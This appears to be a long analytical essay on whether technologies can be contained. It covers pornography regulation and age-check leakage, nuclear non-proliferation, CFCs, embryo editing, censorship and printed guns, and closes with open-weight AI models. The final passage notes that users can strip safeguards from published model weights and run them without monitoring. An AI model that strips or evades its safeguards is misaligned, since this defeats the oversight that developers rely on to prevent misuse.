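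Psychologists ran many experiments between the two commissions. They typically showed violent pornography to male students, then measured their attitudes to rape or their willingness to give a woman what they believed were electric shocks. The psychologists often found an effect, but only on attitudes and staged aggression. Some complained that the Meese commission had made too much of their work, and two of its eleven members also rejected its conclusion about cause. The two commissions disagreed a little less than it seems, since the second was most confident about violent material and the first had considered explicit material of all kinds.

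The Supreme Court allows governments to ban obscene works without proving that they harm anyone. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", must find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex. It must show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. On the same day, in a case about cinemas in Atlanta, the Court held that a state may assume obscenity is harmful without conclusive proof.

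The law professor Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted an ordinance to address the harm of pornography directly, by treating it as discrimination against women. A woman could sue, for example, if someone had coerced her into performing or assaulted her because of a particular work. The mayor of Minneapolis vetoed it. Indianapolis adopted a version in 1984, and a federal appeals court struck it down the next year. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the premise that pornography helps keep women subordinate, but wrote that this only showed its power as speech. The court decided the case on free speech grounds, so better evidence of harm could not have saved the ordinance.

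Other feminists had opposed the ordinance in court, arguing that it portrayed women as needing protection from sex and that officials would use such laws against lesbian and feminist work. Their concern about officials had merit. In 1992 Canada's Supreme Court redefined obscenity around harm, especially to women, and within months the Toronto police charged a gay bookshop over a lesbian magazine.

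### Why obscenity prosecutions declined

Congress first tried to keep online pornography from children in 1996, with a law that made it a crime to display indecent material where minors could see it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so obeying would have meant removing material that adults had a right to see. A narrower 1998 law, which covered only commercial sites, never took effect. The courts thought filters on family computers would probably protect children with less burden on adults.

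*Reno* protected indecent material, but prosecutors could still use the Miller test against obscene material online. In 2008 a federal jury in Tampa convicted a Californian producer, Paul Little, of distributing obscenity. But such cases had become rare. During the 1990s the Justice Department had shifted its efforts towards images of child abuse. The Bush administration set up a task force on adult obscenity in 2005, and the Obama administration closed it in 2011.

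In *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, the economist Todd Kendall (2006) links the lack of online enforcement to the Miller test, which relies on local community standards, while the internet is not local. This is a problem for anyone running a website, but it can help prosecutors, who may be able to bring a case in a conservative district, as the Tampa conviction shows. Prosecutors had a law they could use and mostly chose not to use it, so legal doctrine is unlikely to be the main explanation.

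Technology made that choice more sensible. Pornographic videotapes were a $490 million business by 1992, according to Kendall, before most Americans had heard of the web. Once the material was online, convicting one producer in Florida did nothing about the thousands of other sites, many of them abroad.

The spread of pornography could also change what a jury considered obscene. In 2000 jurors in Utah County acquitted the owner of a video shop after the defence showed that local people were buying similar films through their televisions and at a hotel near the courthouse. Wilson's history left open whether the law became more lenient because pornography was everywhere or because people objected to it less. The Miller test makes these explanations hard to separate, because evidence that many people watch pornography can persuade a jury that the community doesn't object to it.

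### What stayed illegal

Images of child abuse are as easy to copy as any other file, and they never became legal. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that governments may ban sexual images of children whether or not they meet the Miller test, because producing them involves abusing a child. Kendall describes many prosecutions and usually heavy penalties for people who downloaded or distributed such images, during the same years when prosecutors left adult pornography alone.

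No government has eliminated these images. If an imperfect restriction were pointless, the ban on them should be repealed, but hardly anyone wants that. In the model used earlier, p is close to 1, H is very large, and the ban burdens law-abiding adults little, so it is worth having even if it prevents only a small part of the harm. The same reasoning applies to sharing intimate images without consent, which Congress made a federal crime in 2025. So the ease of copying cannot by itself explain why governments gave up on restricting adult pornography.

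### Did the internet change the amount of sexual violence?

The web made pornography much easier to get, and internet access reached some places years before others. Economists used these differences in timing to look for an effect on sexual violence. They mostly had records of internet connections and reported crimes, and did not know what anyone had watched, so a link between internet access and reported sexual violence could have at least three explanations. People might report more crimes once they are online. Offenders might find more victims through the internet, or fewer if they stay at home. Or pornography might change how likely its viewers are to commit an offence.

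Kendall compared American states between 1998 and 2003, when the share of households with internet access at home rose from 29% to 60%. In simplified form, the model was

ln(rape rate) = β × internet access + state + year + controls + error

The state term accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year term for national trends. The controls include age, income, police numbers, alcohol consumption and computer ownership. Kendall estimated that reported rape fell by 7.3% for every 10-percentage-point increase in internet access. Other crimes did not fall in the same way. Arrests for rape fell significantly only among males aged 15 to 19, who mostly lived with their parents and had previously found pornography hardest to get. Kendall concluded that pornography might be a substitute for rape.

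The main weakness is that states did not get the internet at random. Something else changing in the fast-adopting states could have reduced rape. The estimate also depends heavily on the controls, since a simpler comparison without them implied a fall of 17.5%, more than twice as large. Another of Kendall's tests gives the theory some support. Kendall expected a stronger effect where young men outnumbered young women, and the estimates came out in that order: a 15% fall in the third of states with the most young men relative to young women, a 2.9% rise in the middle third and an 11.5% rise in the lowest third. Only the 15% fall was statistically distinguishable from zero.

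Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013), in *Broadband Internet*, used a better source of variation. A Norwegian public programme with limited funds extended broadband to different places at different times between 2000 and 2008, so the timing depended less on local demand. They found that internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. According to a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, published by Good Authority, a political science site, each percentage point of internet use went with 0.14 more rapes per 100,000 people. A rise of 50 points, roughly what happened in Norway, would then mean 7 more rapes per 100,000, when the total was about 15, so the internet would have been responsible for almost half of all reported rapes. Kendall's estimate has a similar problem in the other direction,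 since a rise of 31 points would have prevented about a fifth of reported rapes in five years. Both calculations are rough, because the effects may not grow in proportion to internet use.

In *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, Nolte (2017) compared German towns that were close enough to their telephone exchange to get broadband with towns that were too far away, before and after broadband arrived. Broadband did not work over more than about 4,200 metres of copper wire. West Germany had planned its telephone network forty years earlier, in the 1960s, when the length of the wire did not affect phone calls, so it was an accident which towns fell beyond that limit.

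Nolte reports no effect on rape, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. It is a rise of 0.07 rapes per 10,000 people for 10 percentage points more broadband, with a margin of error of about 0.84 either way. The average rate was 0.67, so the data could fit either a doubling of reported rape or its disappearance.

Reported sexual abuse of children fell by 0.59 cases per 10,000 people for the same 10 points, when the average was about one case. Broadband availability went from zero to 84%, so a straight-line estimate would have it preventing about five cases per 10,000, five times as many as the police recorded. The figure is so large because the method divides a difference in crime by a difference in broadband:

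effect per point = 0.28 more cases / 4.8 points less broadband ≈ 0.059

Towns beyond the limit had only slightly less broadband, so any error in the crime figures becomes much larger in the result. Without the comparison by distance, Nolte found almost no change in child abuse.

The fourth study relies on a single evening, 16 October 2018, when YouTube failed worldwide for two hours and traffic to Pornhub, the largest pornography site, rose to 21% above average. In *When You Can’t Tube… Impact of a Major YouTube Outage on Rapes*, Gibbons and Rossi (2020) examined records from 295 American police forces, which serve 6.4% of the population. These forces recorded 6.5 rapes on an average day, and about four more than usual in the 24 hours from the start of the outage. The whole increase came after YouTube was working again. Gibbons and Rossi think people who had watched pornography during the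 outage remained aroused afterwards.

One day is very little evidence. Four of the 117 Tuesdays in the data had more rapes than the Tuesday of the outage. When Gibbons and Rossi tested randomly chosen days from the full period, between 8% and 15% showed as large a rise, depending on the controls, although the figure was about 1% when they used only the surrounding weeks. If the extra viewing caused the rise, an increase of a fifth for two hours led to about two thirds more rapes over the following day, which seems out of proportion. Police also recorded about a third fewer alcohol offences than expected, so the day may have been unusual for other reasons.

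The reporting explanation is a serious problem for all four studies. Kendall cites a national survey in which victims had not reported 58% of rapes. If the share they reported rose from 42% to 46%, the police figures would rise by almost 10% without any additional crime. Bhuller and colleagues checked data on individual reporting, investigations and convictions, and found no sign that changes in reporting explained the Norwegian increase. Nolte found weak evidence that broadband encouraged reporting in Germany, which would mean that child abuse fell by more than was measured.

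They had more trouble separating the other two explanations. Bhuller and colleagues conclude that internet use made people more likely to offend, but say only that pornography may be why. Nolte notes that police recorded more cases of illegal pornography where broadband had spread, which suggests that people were watching more of it. But Nolte cannot rule out that offenders also used the internet to find victims. Gibbons and Rossi had figures for pornography traffic, but only for the period around one outage.

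These studies should probably leave an undecided reader undecided. Reviews of the psychological research also disagree. One that Gibbons and Rossi cite found no association between pornography and sexual assault, while another found an association that was strongest among men already at high risk of offending. If the second is right, a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people.

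### The return of age checks

The restrictions returned because of concern about children, which Americans largely share, and not because of any of this research. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, cite a survey in which more than half of American children said they had seen pornography before they were 13, and a poll in which 83% of voters supported a national age check.

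Since January 2023 Louisiana has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages with a government ID or similar evidence, and 24 other states have passed similar laws. State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)* puts the number at 27 as of September 2026. Pornhub blocked all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of these states. *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri* (Kellogg, 2026) reports that Pornhub had already left Missouri when the state's law took effect in August 2026, because the attorney general had issued similar rules the year before.

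The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), rejecting a challenge from the pornography industry. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that adults have a right to see material that is obscene only for minors, but no right to see it without proving their age. Because the majority considered the burden on adults incidental, Texas needed to show only that the law served an important interest and did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The challengers objected that children would find similar material elsewhere. The majority answered that a law need not cover every source, so a state may adopt a restriction it knows to be incomplete.

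According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdens adults' access to protected speech because of the speech's content, and that Texas should have to meet the stricter test that normally applies to such laws. The majority distinguished *Reno* on the ground that the earlier laws had barred adults as well as children from the material. This is not very convincing, because the laws of 1996 and 1998 also excused sites that checked ages, for example by credit card. The practical difference is that age checks had become ordinary by 2025.

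Britain passed an age-check law in 2017 and abandoned it two years later without enforcing it. Its second attempt, the Online Safety Act, has required "highly effective" checks since January 2025 on sites that publish their own pornography, and since July 2025 on sites where users upload it. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the British communications regulator Ofcom counts 69 million completed checks on 32 online services in the second half of 2025. On the pornography services it examined, about two thirds of the checks used software that estimates a person's age from their face. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks and another ten had blocked British visitors. But about 20,000 pornography services have British users, and the small ones are much less likely to check ages.

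### Where 100 hours of viewing went

Brown and colleagues analyzed browsing records from about 550,000 American adults for 2022 to 2024. For each state Pornhub withdrew from, they compared time spent on pornography sites in the 16 weeks before the withdrawal with time spent in the two months after it. They used states where Pornhub was still available to estimate what would have happened without the withdrawal. The records came from software on people's own devices, so they included visits to Pornhub even when a virtual private network (VPN) disguised the user's location.

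Before the restrictions, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular sites.

| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that never complied | 2.29 | 50 |
| Continued at sites that complied, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 |
| Moved from those sites to sites that did not comply | 0.49 | 10 |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10 |

Leakage, as defined earlier, was 90%. The laws never affected half of the viewing, because XVideos and XNXX, the largest sites after Pornhub, ignored them. Their parent company is Czech, and it was unclear whether an American state could sue it.

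The 30 hours are inferred, because the records do not show whether someone was using a VPN. Brown and colleagues found that 46% of the time spent on Pornhub continued after the block, most likely through VPNs. Some visitors may only have seen the notice that the site was closed, but those visits should have become rarer as people learned about the block, and the remaining time did not fall.

The panel also consisted mostly of desktop computers, while Pornhub says that 92% of its American visits come from phones. The software did not record private browsing. Some viewing may have moved to social media. Brown and colleagues estimate increases at TikTok and Reddit, but these estimates are imprecise and add up to less than half of the time that disappeared.

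A more important limitation is that the records end in December 2024, six months before *Paxton*, when sites that ignored the laws could still hope the Supreme Court would strike those laws down. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, and KSL's *Utah to start enforcing its law requiring porn sites to verify ages* describes plans for enforcement in Utah. If the states win, the 50 hours could shrink.

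Even if every site complied, much of the viewing would continue. At the sites that did comply, 59% of viewing continued, mostly through VPNs. At that rate, full compliance would leave 59 of the 100 hours. The real figure would probably be higher, because people who now switch to XVideos would have a reason to get a VPN. Some legislators favour putting the age check on the phone or computer itself, which a VPN would not defeat. But sites that ignore the law could ignore the device's signal too.

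### What is known about children

The laws exist to protect children, but Brown and colleagues had no children in their panel, and the indirect evidence they found is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like these younger adults. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, possibly because children had done some of that viewing.

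Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 British children aged 8 to 14, with their agreement, between October 2025 and March 2026, after age checks had become compulsory. Over 28 days, 8% of the children visited a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks. The other half, 4% of all the children, visited at least one site without checks and therefore probably saw pornography.

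Of 4,062 visits, 65% lasted less than ten seconds, as you would expect if a child met an age check and left. But many of these children then tried somewhere else. Most of them had arrived from a search engine at least once, so they were looking for pornography. Almost half of the 257 sites they visited let them in.

Five children visited pornography sites in both this study and an earlier one. In the earlier study, one of them, a 14-year-old boy, spent 26 minutes on pornography, all on Pornhub. In the later one, age checks made him work harder to find pornography, but he still found it, spending an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without an age check.

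One boy's case is weak evidence, and Ofcom cannot say how many children the checks have stopped. It changed its methods between the two studies and warns against comparing them. On iPhones, turning on a VPN switched off the tracking, so the study may have missed some of the children who got round the checks. The figures also leave out everyone aged 15 to 17 and one child who spent almost 16 hours on these sites, more than all the others combined. In a separate survey, 5% of children told Ofcom that they had used a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people, though others may not have wanted to admit it.

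### Is a 10% fall a failure?

The American laws were not officially meant to stop adults watching pornography, and they mostly didn't. By the laws' own standard, the ten hours that adults gave up are a loss, because adults had a right to the material, as the majority in *Paxton* accepted. Many lost access because Pornhub blocked them, while others may not have wanted to give a pornography site their ID. Someone who thinks pornography is bad for adults will count the same ten hours as a benefit. Brown and colleagues take no position, because they measured time and not welfare.

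A 10% fall in viewing could mean that the laws prevented more or less than 10% of any harm from viewing, depending on who stopped. Among people who visited these sites at all, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds. The ten hours of viewing that moved to other sites could even increase harm, if those sites are less careful about removing videos of abuse.

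Sites that expect to escape punishment have good commercial reasons to ignore the laws. Pornhub, which obeyed them, lost more than half of its viewing time in the affected states, and almost all of the time that moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX. In Britain, Ofcom also found that many sites with age checks lost visitors sharply, while some without them became more popular.

How well the checks work on children probably depends on the child's age and determination. An eight-year-old who follows a link out of curiosity will often meet an age check and go no further, which most parents would consider worthwhile, but a persistent 14-year-old will find a site that doesn't check. Ofcom concludes that the checks work on individual sites but not yet across the whole system. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but there is no comparable measurement from before July 2025, so even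 the claim about individual sites is partly inferred from those ten-second visits.

### What had been settled

The older settlement still holds for adults. None of the state laws makes pornography illegal for them, courts still protect their right to see it, and in practice they can still get it, as the 90% leakage shows. The reopened dispute is over whether websites must keep children out. Courts had blocked two attempts to require this, partly because checking ages was expensive and filters looked like a better alternative. Those judgements depended on the technology of the time, and they stopped holding once age checks became cheap and common.

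The debate about children had ended partly because enforcement was infeasible and partly because of a ruling on rights. It reopened when enforcement became easier and the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test. Neither change depended on new evidence that pornography harms children, and most legislators did not think they needed any. In *Paxton*, the Court treated shielding children from sexual content as an important interest that states have long pursued, and did not ask Texas to measure the harm.

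The new laws could help provide that evidence because they took effect in different states at different times. So far, researchers have mostly used the differences in timing to measure searches, visits and time spent.

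## Technologies that were contained, and predictions that failed

Age checks in American states reduced adults' viewing of pornography by about 10%. This fits the view that a technology will spread whatever legislators do, but that view has been wrong about several other technologies. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, hardly anyone still makes the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and very few scientists have tried to create a gene-edited child.

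### Kennedy's warning

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether there was still hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that without one there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). In 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device in 1974. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, counts nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

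*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reports that Kennedy was relying on a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973, and thought many more could follow as it became two to five times cheaper. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built one, though South Africa later dismantled its six weapons. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never did. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built the bomb.

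Kennedy's figures were predictions of what would happen if diplomacy failed. Few countries have the bomb today, which may be because governments' efforts worked or because fewer countries wanted it than Kennedy feared. McNamara's estimates give some support to the second explanation. He estimated that Canada was only one or two years from a first test, closer than any other country without the bomb except China, but he rated its motivation "very low", and Canada never built a weapon. By 1985 American intelligence analysts had concluded that developing countries had weaker incentives to acquire nuclear weapons than people had once thought.

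### What kept the number down, and what it cost

Producing the highly enriched uranium or plutonium is the hard part of making a nuclear bomb. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.58 billion on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made these materials. It had spent $74 million, less than a twentieth as much, on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A government that knows how to design a bomb must therefore still build a large plant or find someone willing to sell it one.

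Nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell, which is why AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the non-proliferation system "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium, so a country can have nuclear electricity without taking the most dangerous steps. Civilian and military uses are less separate than they suggest, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and India made its 1974 device in supposedly peaceful facilities.

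The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, but its inspectors depend on each country to let them in. Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to the 90% needed for weapons and could be enough for ten bombs. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), inspectors should verify such material every month but have been unable to since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared another enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

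Alliances made some countries less eager to have their own nuclear weapons. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, credit American persuasion and pressure with ending programmes in West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. In return for an ally's restraint, the United States takes on the risk of fighting a nuclear war to defend it. Its protection can also frighten the ally's enemies into seeking weapons. The United States has also had to offer more over time. In 2023, after North Korea's missiles had made the American promise to defend South Korea less believable, the United States offered South Korea closer consultation and more visible military support. South Korea only reaffirmed its existing promise not to build a bomb.

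Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting them. A study of only the countries under sanctions would miss this effect. Contributors to a roundtable at H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, criticised Miller's emphasis on sanctions. Other causes are hard to exclude, because the Soviet Union was cooperating and supplier countries were tightening their own controls in the same period.

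Force has been the riskiest tool. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and suggested doing it jointly with the Soviet Union, which refused. Officials eventually decided that China's bomb did not justify risking a wider war. The 2025 attacks on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its other enrichment plants, and more strikes on the country followed in February 2026. The bombing reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left other governments knowing much less about what remains, and Iran now refuses to discuss renewed inspections while the United States is threatening it.

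*Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) treats all these tools as parts of one American effort, which makes it hard to tell how much each achieved. Scarce material probably mattered most for countries that wanted a bomb and could not easily make one. It explains much less about why Canada and Germany, which could have built one, did not.

The success is also only in limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The nine that have them hold about 12,187 warheads, and SIPRI expects the total to start growing again. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states are meant to do without the bomb while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. The treaty's last three review conferences, the latest in May 2026, ended without an agreed document.

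### Ozone: a few factories and a substitute

For decades manufacturers used cheap gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, and every country eventually joined.

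The first governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They could act on incomplete evidence because restricting CFCs was fairly cheap and likely to work. A few chemical companies made most of the supply, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and these companies could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories.

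Production of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened if production had grown by 3% a year instead. In the simulation, about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

Some people evaded the controls on CFCs. Smugglers brought the gases into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The violation could be detected because the gas was in the air, whereas copying a file leaves no such trace. Many of the substitutes for CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

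### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver predicted that parents would pay for genetic improvements and that the global market would prevent governments from stopping them. From 2012, the editing method CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point, made the laboratory work much easier.

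In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Other scientists condemned the experiment as dangerous and medically unnecessary, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications to try it.

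There has been little demand for the embryo editing that these rules restrict. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A scientist who edits embryos anyway risks prison and a ruined career, and needs a fertility clinic to cooperate.

Between 2018 and 2025 nobody publicly reported another birth, though a clinic that broke the law would have reason to hide one. The restraint may not last, because in 2025 investors funded American companies that hoped to make embryo editing safe. If it became safe and offered advantages that embryo testing cannot, demand could grow quickly and Silver's prediction could still come true.

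### Internet control and the Beijing experiment

The internet is a harder case because information is so easy to copy. In *Taming the Web* (MIT Technology Review, 2001), the journalist Charles Mann disputed three reasons for the popular belief that nobody could control the internet: that it was too international, too interconnected and too full of hackers.

One example was Swaptor, a music-swapping service based on the Caribbean island of Nevis, which had not ratified the relevant copyright treaties. Swaptor kept its index on five servers in Virginia, probably because the island's internet cable was too small for such a service. The servers were a few miles from the American record industry's headquarters, and an engineer traced them in minutes.

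Gnutella had also become easier to attack. Its search messages overwhelmed home modems, so programmers added fast central machines and indexes that copyright owners could target.

Mann accepted that hackers would break any software lock, but expected companies to build controls into hardware. Within three days of a Stephen King e-book's release, someone had put an unlocked copy of the computer version on the internet, but nobody cracked the version for a dedicated reading device. Mann was too optimistic about internet providers as enforcers, since file sharing continued for many years. Mann was right about the power of companies that control devices. In 2017 Apple removed many virtual private network apps from its Chinese app store to comply with Chinese rules.

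Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether people would read banned news if they could easily reach it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free tools to get past the government's blocks. Nearly half of these students never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

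Chen and Yang gave another group the same tools and, for four months, small rewards for answering quizzes about foreign news reports. These students started reading foreign news and kept doing so after the rewards stopped. They learned about censored events and became more critical of the government. They passed on only a little of what they learned to other students.

The experiment supports Bambauer's view that leaky censorship can work well on ordinary readers. Most students did not want banned news, partly because they had never seen what it offered. But the quizzes show that this lack of interest was not permanent. An experiment in ordinary times also reveals little about a political crisis, when millions of people might suddenly want banned news and share it.

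### 3D-printed guns: a free file and a costly object

Gun design files are as easy to copy as music files, but somebody still has to make the gun. In 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that fires one shot. The State Department ordered his organisation, Defense Distributed, to take the files down under the export rules that had once covered encryption. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times. After years of litigation, the government moved oversight of most such files to the Commerce Department in 2020. Its rules require a licence to post files that a 3D printer can use directly.

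American federal law generally allows people to make guns for their own use, as long as security scanners can detect them. The ban on undetectable guns runs until 2031. In 2022 federal regulators began treating many kits of unfinished gun parts as firearms, which meant that the kits needed serial numbers and buyers needed background checks. The Supreme Court upheld that rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. The ruling gives regulators power over companies that sell kits, but not over people who print the parts at home.

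Some states have tried to close that gap. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give printable gun files to people without a firearms licence. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to block the printing of gun parts. Regulating printers is more promising than regulating files, but the blocking software would have to distinguish gun parts from ordinary tubes and brackets, and skilled hobbyists could replace it.

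Everytown, an American gun-control group, found that police in 20 cities recovered about 325 printed guns in 2024, roughly ten times as many as in 2020. That growth started from a very small number, in a country where people own hundreds of millions of factory-made guns. Most Americans who want a gun can buy a better one with less trouble. Printing is more attractive where guns are scarce. Rebels in Myanmar have used the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can build without regulated gun parts. The rebels still need ammunition, which is difficult to make at home.

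### When everyone expects the others to go ahead

A belief that a technology is bound to spread can help it to spread. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build a risky technology. If both hold back, each gains 10, and if both build it, each gains 4. A country that builds alone gains 8, while the other gets nothing. If q is the probability that the other country builds, then

value of holding back = 10(1 − q)

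value of building = 8(1 − q) + 4q

Holding back is better for a country only if q, the probability that the other country builds, is below 1/3. Both countries would prefer that neither builds, but if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will build, both go ahead, which makes their fears look justified.

The result depends on the payoffs. If building alone were worth 12, a country would do better to build regardless of what it expected its rival to do. Correcting its expectations would then not change its choice, and the two countries would need an agreement with penalties. Nuclear policy has addressed both problems, using inspections to reassure countries about their rivals and sanctions to make building less attractive.

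American officials worried about this kind of spiral after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* records their fear that a bomb in India or Japan would set off a chain reaction in countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt. Pakistan did follow India, but Japan and Egypt did not build bombs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Israel's bomb didn't set off a regional chain reaction either. It warns that calling proliferation unavoidable gives other governments an excuse to start their own weapons programs.

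In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) finds similar reasoning in the politics of AI, where governments drop safeguards because they fear losing a race, and so leave everyone less safe. Abiri argues that they gain little by doing so, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is a good argument against giving up safety rules for a short-lived lead. But because AI capabilities spread so quickly, one country's restraint may do little to slow the others. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, though much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, which may not be a reliable guide to AI.

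Mann noticed another way such beliefs can backfire. Campaigners who insisted that nobody could control the internet were staying out of the argument over how to control it, which left large companies to write the rules.

### Are the examples of restraint a biased sample?

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that societies held back from despite strong incentives to pursue them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of those vaccines for decades. Grace uses the list to show that restraint is fairly common, not that it is always wise, and the vaccine case looks like a serious mistake.

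A sceptic can reply that these examples are a biased sample, because the list includes only technologies that societies have resisted so far. If someone clones a human next year, cloning will drop off it. Some of the restraint may also be an illusion. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Other technologies may have been less tempting than they looked, because they were expensive or did not work well.

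Selection can also hide successes. Sanctions look weak if we ignore the countries they deterred, and people rarely remember technologies that were abandoned early. A fairer test would start from a list written before the outcome was known. McNamara's list of eight countries is one example, and half of them never built a bomb. The list covers only one technology and depended on McNamara's judgement, but it is enough to reject the claim that a technology always spreads to everyone who could have it.

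| Technology | Predicted spread | Actual spread | Decisive property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 15 or 20 countries by 1975 | Six or seven in 1975, nine in 2026 | Scarce material, and weaker demand than Kennedy feared |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Growth of 3% a year without a treaty | Production down about 99% | Few producers, with substitutes to sell |
| Heritable genome editing | A market that governments could not stop | Three known children by 2025 | Weak demand |
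| Uncensored news in China | Information would get round any block | Few students read it, even with free tools | Low demand |
| 3D-printed guns | A gun for anyone with a printer | Rare but increasing | Easier ways to get a gun |

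## Open-weight AI models: what can still be restricted

Unlike a gun design, which still has to be made into a gun, an AI model's weights are a finished product that anyone can download and use with a computer that can run it. Developers in China and the United States now publish models that are a few months behind the best closed ones. Governments can't take back a published model, but they may still influence which models developers publish next and who has the chips to train them.

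### What changes when the weights are public

Because a closed model runs only on its developer's service, the developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers, repair defeated safeguards, or withdraw the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Users can run the model unmonitored and remove its safeguards.

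In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced its model GLM-5.3 and acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

Developers can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but they have trouble enforcing it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, mentions allegations that people had used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

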